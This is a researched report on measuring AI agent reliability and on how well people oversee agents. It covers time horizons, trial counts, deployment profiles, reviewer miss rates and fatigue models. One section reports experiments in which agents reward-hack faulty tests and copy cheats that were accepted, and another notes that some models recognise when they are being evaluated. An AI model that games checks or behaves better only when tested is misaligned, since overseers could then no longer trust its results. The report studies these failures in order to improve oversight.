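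Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people doing the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

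Time horizons rose quickly in 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A few months later, Claude Mythos reached about 16 hours, according to Marcus in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The horizon is much shorter at 80% success, at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

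Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has horizons for 95% or 99% success. A rough extrapolation is possible. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, METR's type of curve gives the chance of success on a task of length $t$ as:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Success rates of 50% on 16-hour tasks and 80% on 4-hour tasks give a steepness $k$ of 1. The model would then reach 95% success on tasks of about 50 minutes, 99% on tasks of just under 10 minutes, and 99.9% on tasks of about a minute.

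These figures are probably wrong, because the curve doesn't fit short tasks well. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. An agency that split its agent's 30-minute tasks into 2-minute ones might therefore see little improvement.

The horizons are also uncertain. Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the benchmark has few very long tasks and the model can do most of the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler finds that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the estimate of how fast they double barely changes. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its revised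 task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities were still getting harder to measure.

Results from real work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

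Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks with generally skilled programmers, who may need up to ten times as long as someone who knows the company's code. Benchmark tasks also need answers that a computer can mark, which a lot of office work doesn't have. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for employees. The benefits agency would do better to test its agent on its own benefit claims than to convert a published time horizon into a failure rate.

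### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose the agency runs $n$ independent trials and sees no harmful errors. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean run would be $(1-p)^n$. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the agency needs this chance to be at most 5%:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives about 3,000 trials. For 1 in 10,000, it gives about 30,000, or about 47,000 if the system fails once during the test. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to establish the right answer to each claim, 30,000 trials would take 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work.

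Repeating the same tasks reveals less about an agent's reliability than testing it on new ones. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 airline tasks five times each, for a total of 130 trials. If an agent passed them all and the trials were independent, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 2.3%. But if the agent always gave the same result on the same task, only 26 of the trials would be informative, and the limit would rise to 11%.

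Testing a whole system is an impractical way to show that its failure rate is very small. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by test flights alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, so engineers have to calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. This method is harder to apply to AI agents because they don't divide so neatly into parts.

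The agency can learn more from its trials by concentrating on difficult claims. If 2% of its claims involve unusual payroll records, and the agent handles 1,500 of these without a harmful error, the agency can be 95% confident that their harmful error rate is below 0.2%. They would then contribute fewer than 4 harmful errors per 100,000 claims overall. The agency would still need a separate upper bound on the error rate for ordinary claims, and it would have to recognise unusual records before the agent did.

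### A profile for each deployment

When a failure rate holds only under certain conditions, someone has to record those conditions. In a working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a standard document for this. Hsu supervised banks as acting US Comptroller of the Currency. The group wrote the draft partly because guidance from US banking agencies in April 2026 left AI agents outside the rules on model risk.

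A Profile covers one deployment, meaning a particular version of a model with its tools, access rights, settings and responsible owner. It claims that the agent works reliably within four limits:

- an autonomy tier, from T0 (the agent only makes suggestions) to T4 (it acts without approval, and software blocks anything outside its limits)
- an operational design domain, the setting in which it may work
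- the classes of action it may and may not take
- a control envelope, the safeguards that contain it.

The agency's agent would probably be in T3, because it handles whole claims and asks for help when it is unsure. Hsu and colleagues say the risk in this tier lies in the handoff to a person.

Each limit suggests a test that the deployment could fail. For instance, a claim about autonomy fails if the approval logs show that people accept everything by reflex. A Profile also has minimum standards, called floors. An agent that falls below a safety floor doesn't get a Profile, however good its average performance. At Level 1, the institution compiles its own evidence. Level 2 requires tests where the agent runs, and Level 3 requires an independent assessor to run those tests.

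A new model, extra tools, wider access or weaker controls can void the Profile or narrow its scope. This is right in principle, but it could require a lot of testing. If the agency allowed at most 1 harmful error in 10,000 and its supplier replaced the model twice a year, it might need 60,000 trials a year without a harmful error. Hsu and colleagues allow partial retesting after some changes, but this helps only if the agency can tell which results a change affects.

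They also point out that profiling agents one at a time can miss problems in a platform the agents share. Banks increasingly build many agents on one platform, where an overly permissive access setting would affect all of them without appearing in any single agent's Profile. They would therefore give the platform its own Profile.

### Failures that spread between agents

The beta factor describes common causes of failure, such as a shared platform. AI agents that read each other's work can also pass failures on directly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions forbade them to get around the tests and told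 them to report an impossible task.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. A further experiment traced most of the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that later saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

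Given such figures, a calculation that treats agents as independent greatly underestimates the chance that they all cheat. If each of four agents cheats 7% of the time, that calculation puts the chance that all four cheat at about 1 in 42,000. But the chance that at least one of them cheats at first is 25%. If its cheat is accepted and each of the others then has a 94% chance of copying it, the chance that all four end up cheating is roughly one in five.

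The contrast between 94% and 4% may overstate the effect of seeing the cheat, because the agents' real teammates produced the record, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead the next to cheat anyway. In another experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. Adding one to a record that had none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% in the older gpt-4.1.

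Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

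Catching cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system accepted anything. When the warning was about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning was about an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends withholding the "accepted" label until work has passed hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid has not tested this.

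Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates would not carry over to benefit claims. The agency should still test its agents together, with the shared notes they would have at work. If one agent found that it could skip a slow earnings check and still have its decisions accepted, a test of a single agent would not show how far the shortcut could spread.

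### What tests miss after release

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a survey of the problems that remain once a system is in use, based on three workshops and 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which can't reproduce the variety of real use, and that a model may give different responses to the same input. Organisations therefore have to keep measuring how systems behave after release, but validated methods are still scarce.

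Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. An organisation can do well in one and badly in another. For example, on the day the payroll layout changes, the agency's operational monitoring would show a fast service with no outages, and only functionality monitoring could show that the refusals were wrong.

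The survey lists several problems, including how to detect gradual drift, how to keep logs when a system runs across several sets of infrastructure, and how to capture the ways people and AI systems change each other's behaviour. Companies share little information about their data, model components and incidents. Practitioners also haven't settled who should monitor, how often, or how much of the work a person needs to check. The survey records these problems but doesn't test solutions.

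Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which Rao and colleagues note raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card (the safety document it publishes with a model) quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Evaluation awareness doesn't prove that a model behaves better in tests, but if it does behave better, 30,000 clean trials put a limit only on its failure rate in tests, not in real use.

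The agency can partly solve this problem by letting the agent decide real claims and then having experts check a random sample. The agent can't tell which claims will be checked, because the sample is chosen after it decides. If the experts notice every error, a sample of 3,000 with no harmful errors would put the rate of harmful errors below 1 in 1,000. If they miss 20% of harmful errors, the agency needs a sample of 3,750, and if they miss 60%, it needs 7,500. This kind of check is harder to arrange for rare catastrophes.

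## Experiments and field studies of people overseeing AI

The 20% and 60% miss rates in the agency's event tree are invented. In experiments published in 2026, people let through 24% to 86% of the errors or unsafe actions researchers had planted, depending on the task, the reviewers and what they could see.

### Hidden defects in code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the other two, it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements (a silent defect). The instructions included a warning that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the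 agent.

They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, a miss rate of 61%. Laziness explains little of this, because in 65 of the 71 tasks they did more checking than the study required. Most of the failures happened further along:

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Examined a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
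| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would miss it. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the defect, because the balance should be zero. A reviewer at the benefits agency who adds up the earnings on the screen is doing the same kind of check as rerunning the example. Comparing one month's total with a payslip would reveal the double counting.

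Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. They saw their results after the first three tasks, but their average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed. The agency therefore can't find its weakest reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so requiring at least ten minutes per claim might not help much. Keystrokes would be a worse measure of effort than time. People who resolved a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading, compared with 43% for those who missed it.

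More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The benefit of programming skill is a reason to worry about losing it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automating routine work takes away the practice people need when the automation fails, and one of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described their own coding as "getting rusty". An interview and a comparison between different people can't show how fast skill declines. But if the agency's staff stop deciding claims themselves, its newer reviewers will have had little practice at making the decisions they check.

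### Approving an agent's next action

People who use AI agents often have to decide only whether to allow the next action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make this decision 12 times each. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set at the start. For example, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the agent filled the file with raw invoices several steps earlier.

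Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

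Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. With each of the two fullest displays, people still approved 7 out of 30 violations that depended on a long chain of steps.

The fuller displays also led people to refuse more safe requests. This matters little when half of the requests are unsafe. But if only 1 in 1,000 were unsafe, reviewers would refuse about 185 safe requests for every unsafe one they stopped, at the rates in the table, with either the first display or the last. Few people would keep refusing that often, and as they became less strict they would probably let more unsafe requests through.

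In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of this overreach. They may have allowed some of the other 40% because they wanted the extra help, so not all of it can be counted as missed overreach. In this group, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post about the trip.

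In a second group, an AI model approved harmless actions and asked the person about the rest, which cut prompts from 18 to 10. This group blocked 54%, so fewer prompts did not make them stricter. A third group wrote standing rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for four kinds of action, and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. They felt as much in control as everyone else. Yan recruited extra people for this group after the random assignment, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

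Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the highest miss rate, though the company has an interest in the result. In the study, 1,053 paid testers used Anthropic's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, although people who got through that many may have been clicking quickly from the start.

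Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no files of their own to lose. Of the 116 commands the classifier let through, people had stopped only 6. They would have stopped about 16 if the two sets of misses were independent, so the commands that got past the classifier were harder for people too, as with the dependent failures in the agency's event tree. Adding these reviewers behind the classifier would reduce its miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

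### Automation bias and the opposite mistake

Automation bias probably explains some of these misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

People also miss errors when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials of scientific peer review with planted errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses helped only a little. To separate automation bias from ordinary carelessness, an experiment needs a group that makes the same decisions without AI.

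In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) report an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. Some chose alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

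Participants were as likely to follow the fair system as the generic one. Those who chose without AI tended to favour women. Those who used the fair system did not show this bias, while those who used the generic system discriminated against women.

Participants did not follow the advice blindly, though. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always complying. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject even good advice from a machine. A manager at one of these companies would have seen staff disagreeing with the AI system every day and might have concluded that oversight was working. The discrimination appeared only when the researchers analysed all the decisions together.

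People can reject correct advice more often than they follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and in both samples they were more likely to reject correct advice.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as following AI when it is right and disregarding it when it is wrong. This seems to be difficult. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), found that people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two did alone.

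An experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) helps explain why. It included 122 questions on which the AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions the model got right, but gave no meaningful gain on the 76 it got wrong. This gap did not appear when people worked on parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. The result gives some experimental support to the anchoring that Carlucci and colleagues derived theoretically. It also counts against the benefits agency's practice of showing reviewers the agent's decision on the low-confidence claims referred to them.

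### Oversight at work

Unlike participants in an experiment, people at work partly decide for themselves what to review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about the software agents they use. Much of the oversight took place before the agent had produced anything, when the developers configured limits and worked out a plan with it. Later they watched it work and reviewed the result.

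The developers found the agent's code difficult to review, and some coped by treating passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This is an understandable way to save time, but it is also how Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed silent defects. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers' aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and most were heavy users of agents, so other workplaces may differ. Interviews also can't provide a miss rate, because people can't report errors they never noticed.

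According to Anthropic's usage data, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the 97% does not measure how often users miss unsafe ones. Users may reject plans more often because they read them more carefully, or just because plans more often need changing.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve. Unlike automation bias, it can occur even when the person doesn't trust the system. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, argues that people may approve repeatedly because of habit, tiredness or deadlines, so a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence that the user wants the same decision made automatically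 in future.

Many people get rid of the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's agent start in a mode that skips them. If a quarter of the referred claims at the benefits agency went through on an "approve all" button, and reviewers missed 60% of the errors in the rest, the combined miss rate for referred claims would be:

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.60 = 0.70$$

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Some reports describe confirmed damage and others only a weakness. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for anyone to judge the request; six had both problems. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine,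 but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

Nobody was reviewing in most of the 105 cases, so a more careful reviewer would have made no difference. In those cases, training people to read permission prompts would be less useful than sending fewer prompts or making the agent's changes reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and asks permission mainly for sensitive files. The wording of the remaining prompts still matters. Most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

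These 290 reports can't be used to estimate how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. People also have little reason to report a mistake they caught in time. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that include when they noticed it, but this figure is probably too high, since damage that nobody notices rarely gets reported. Of the reports that include whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss.

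### Conditions for effective oversight

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight. At the least demanding level, a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches its limits. At the second level, the person detects errors and decides whether to override them. At the most demanding level, the person and the AI system do better together than either would alone. The benefits agency needs at least the second level. Its reviewer needs information that shows the double-counted wages, enough knowledge of payroll to spot them, and the ability to stop the letter. If any of these is missing, the agency has given someone responsibility without the means to prevent harm, which Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control.

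More information helped Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, but a better-looking display can make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports on three studies in which people missed errors in the record of an agent's steps. A redesigned record made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. Its green ticks may have contributed, because the software sometimes marked requirements as met when the agent had not met them.

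*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's, and give a reason whether they agree or disagree with it. It adds that overriding the AI must not damage anyone's career, as it could at an agency that counts decisions per hour. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study wanted to know when they were supposed to override the AI and whether their past decisions had turned out well.

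Having people make their own decision before they see the AI's advice can reduce overreliance, according to *Human-AI Complementarity*, but some kinds of explanation reduce it only by making people distrust good advice as well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review, found that attempts to improve appropriate reliance had a positive effect in seven cases, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. The agency should therefore test any change on its own reviewers before relying on it.

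### Planting errors among real claims

To run such a test, someone outside the review team takes claims whose correct outcome is known, changes some of the agent's decisions to wrong ones, and mixes the claims in with the day's work. After the reviewer decides, the software withdraws the claim so that no false letter goes out. The agency records whether the reviewer caught the error, how long the decision took, and how many claims the reviewer had already handled that day. It also needs claims that the agent decided correctly, to see how often reviewers overturn a correct decision.

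The advantage of planting errors is that the researchers know the right answer. The alternative is to have a senior colleague recheck ordinary claims, but experts disagree. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training looked for major errors in 40 data analyses done by AI. Their agreement was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

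Override rates are hard to interpret without planted errors. Suppose an agent decides 1,000 claims and makes 10 harmful errors, and a reviewer overrides it 30 times. The reviewer may have caught all 10 errors and overridden 20 good decisions, or missed every error and overridden 30 good decisions. A falling override rate is equally ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped reading.

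The number of planted errors is a compromise between precision and realism. If the agency refers 10,000 claims a year to reviewers, plants 100 errors and finds that reviewers miss 60, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 50% to 69%, well above the 20% in the first version of the event tree. But if 1 in 1,000 of the referred claims already had a harmful error, planting 100 more raises the number of errors reviewers meet from 10 to 110. Planting 20 would be more realistic, but if reviewers missed 12 of them, the interval would run from about 39% to 78%.

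Reviewers who learn that errors are common have good reason to check more. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests this on an AI reviewer of financial statements, which had to weigh the burden of checking a figure against the harm of letting an error through. It checked either nothing or everything in 96% of its reviews, and switched from nothing to everything when the stated share of faulty drafts rose from 2% to 5%. People would probably change more gradually, but if an agency told reviewers that it had planted errors, they could still check more carefully than usual during the test, and the agency would overestimate their normal level of care.

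Feedback has a similar effect. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results, though practice may explain some of the gain. An obvious failure also seemed to make them more alert for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had a correct task in between, so this finding is tentative. If the effect is real, telling reviewers immediately about a planted error would improve their next few decisions, which may be worthwhile in itself. The agency should wait until the end of the month to tell them if it wants to measure their normal performance.

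The agency should also report a separate miss rate for each type of error. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants resolved 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, so a different set of tasks would have produced quite a different overall figure.

### Why a miss rate may not transfer

The agency might want to save itself the trouble and borrow a published figure:

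| Study | Reviewers | How common the problems were | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | Half of the requests | 24% to 55%, depending on the display |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 actions | 40% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | A silent defect in 2 of 6 tasks | 61% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One command per session | 86% |

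If the agency makes 100 harmful errors a year and responds late to 25% of those that reviewers miss, miss rates of 24% and 86% would lead to 6 and about 21 serious harms a year. The studies differ in too many ways to show which rate is right for the agency. The highest miss rate comes from the study where dangerous items were rarest, and they would be rare at the agency too, so its rate may be towards the high end. But the agency's reviewers are trained for the job and know that a family's income depends on their work, which may lower the rate.

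An experiment can show what causes people to miss a problem, because the researchers can change one thing and hold the rest constant. Field studies show what people do over months with their own work at stake, including whether they switch a safeguard off, an option most experiments don't give them. Both kinds of study have found that people accept a passed test or a routine-looking prompt as good enough, and that they can stay active without checking carefully. Their numbers are harder to compare. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that people in one laboratory study changed 7% of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice, while judges in one field study followed recommendations 70% of the time. The 7% counts only changed predictions, but the 70% includes every case in which the judge would have made the same decision anyway.

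Behaviour also changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to the recommendations of a risk-scoring tool and then drifted back towards their old habits. A one-hour experiment would have captured only one of these phases.

The quality of the AI system can also affect how well people oversee it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study in which more experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped making an effort. If a new version of the agency's agent halves the harmful errors from 100 to 50 a year, but reviewers come to trust it and their miss rate doubles from 20% to 40%, 20 wrong decisions a year still go out. That trust may take months to build, so planting errors only immediately before and after the upgrade could miss the effect.

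## Simulations of reviewers and of regulators

An experiment measures miss rates only at the workloads tested. The benefits agency may want to know what would happen if it referred twice as many claims to the same staff, but it can't responsibly test this on real claimants. A simulation can estimate miss rates at any workload, but its builders have to assume how people behave when they are busy or tired.

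### Error probabilities for human tasks

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the branch of probabilistic risk assessment that deals with people. Analysts give each task a basic error probability and adjust it for conditions such as workload, available time and training. Ronald Boring and Harold Blackman of Idaho National Laboratory describe one HRA method, SPAR-H. The analyst starts with a standard rate of error for thinking and another for actions, then multiplies by eight factors. Most factors raise the rate when conditions are poor, and some can also lower it when conditions are good.

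Suppose a reviewer at the agency has a basic miss rate of 1%. An analyst multiplies it by 10 because there is too little time, by 5 because the payroll records are complicated, and by 3 because the reviewer is new (all figures are invented). The product is 150%, which is impossible for a probability. The analyst can avoid this by multiplying the odds instead, so that 1 to 99 becomes 150 to 99, a miss rate of 60%. If the agency gave the reviewer enough time, the factor of 10 would disappear and the rate would fall to 13%.

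That answer is useful to a manager if the factor of 10 is right. A newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), IDHEAS-ECA, divides a task into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding, acting and coordinating with other teams. Analysts then consider what could make each part fail. The NRC supports the method with data from plant records, simulators, experiments and other industries, and with expert judgement. But Xiao, Zhu and colleagues still find in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) that good data are scarce and that human reliability analysis relies heavily on experts.

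The best test of these methods took place at a reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. For the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), 14 crews of licensed operators dealt with simulated emergencies while 13 teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular tasks. The analysts didn't see the crews' results, and the staff who recorded those results didn't see the predictions.

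One task was to find and isolate a leaking steam generator. All 14 crews succeeded in the ordinary version, but 7 failed when the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak were missing. The analysts' predictions differed greatly between methods, even for the same task, and several were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. Some analysts correctly identified what would make a task difficult but hardly changed their estimate of the probability of failure. No method was consistently cautious, so a regulator can't assume that any particular method gives a safe upper limit on that probability.

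The analysts were too pessimistic about recovery. Some crews missed the deadline for starting an emergency cooling procedure, and most analysts expected this to make a further failure much more likely. All of those crews started the procedure before the reactor core would have been damaged. The NRC concludes that analysts should consider what new information people receive after a mistake, as well as whether the same people are involved. In the agency's event tree, a late response might be more likely after a reviewer misses an error, because the error is hard to spot. But the response team also sees complaints that the reviewer never saw, which could make a late response less likely.

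It is unclear how well nuclear error rates would apply to the agency. A reactor crew knows from the alarms that something is wrong, while a reviewer checking a plausible earnings total may have no such warning.

### A reviewer who gets tired

Human reliability analysis (HRA) usually treats workload as a condition the analyst sets beforehand. But the workload of a person reviewing AI actions depends on the escalation rate, so the rule that decides what people check also affects how well they check it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this effect for a coding agent.

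Turan labelled 125 possible actions, deliberately including many hard cases, and classed 42 as safe, 52 as needing a person's approval and 31 as actions that should be blocked. The simulation counts the last two groups as dangerous. Simple rules and a language model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score at or above a chosen threshold go to the reviewer, and the others run unchecked.

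The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews, $\ell$, exceeds a capacity $C$. After that, each further review reduces the chance of a catch by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%:

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0, \ell - C)\big)$$

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's reliability is 100% at the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. A low threshold therefore wastes attention on safe actions, and a high one lets dangerous actions run unchecked. Turan tried different thresholds and found the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

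| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the reviewer never tired or made mistakes, escalating everything would be safest. Turan also evaluated the risk-scoring system by itself, with a penalty of 50 for allowing an action that should have been blocked and 1 for a needless escalation. Escalating almost everything then gave the lowest total penalty, because the scores were too poor to identify many actions as safe. An organisation that assumed a perfect reviewer would therefore choose a much higher escalation rate than the one that works best in the fatigue model.

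Turan says that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The reviewer never recovers during the simulation. If a short break after every 25 reviews restored full reliability, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch everything at an escalation rate of 100%. If two people shared all 125 actions, with the dangerous ones spread evenly, they would miss about 23% of them, compared with 51% for one person. The model supports hiring staff or scheduling breaks at least as strongly as it supports escalating less.

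The 51% is lower than the 57% in the table because the result depends on the order of the actions. If every action is escalated and capacity is 25, the formula gives a miss rate of 37% when all the dangerous actions come first and 74% when they all come last. An organisation that copied the 64% rule would be relying partly on the order of one list.

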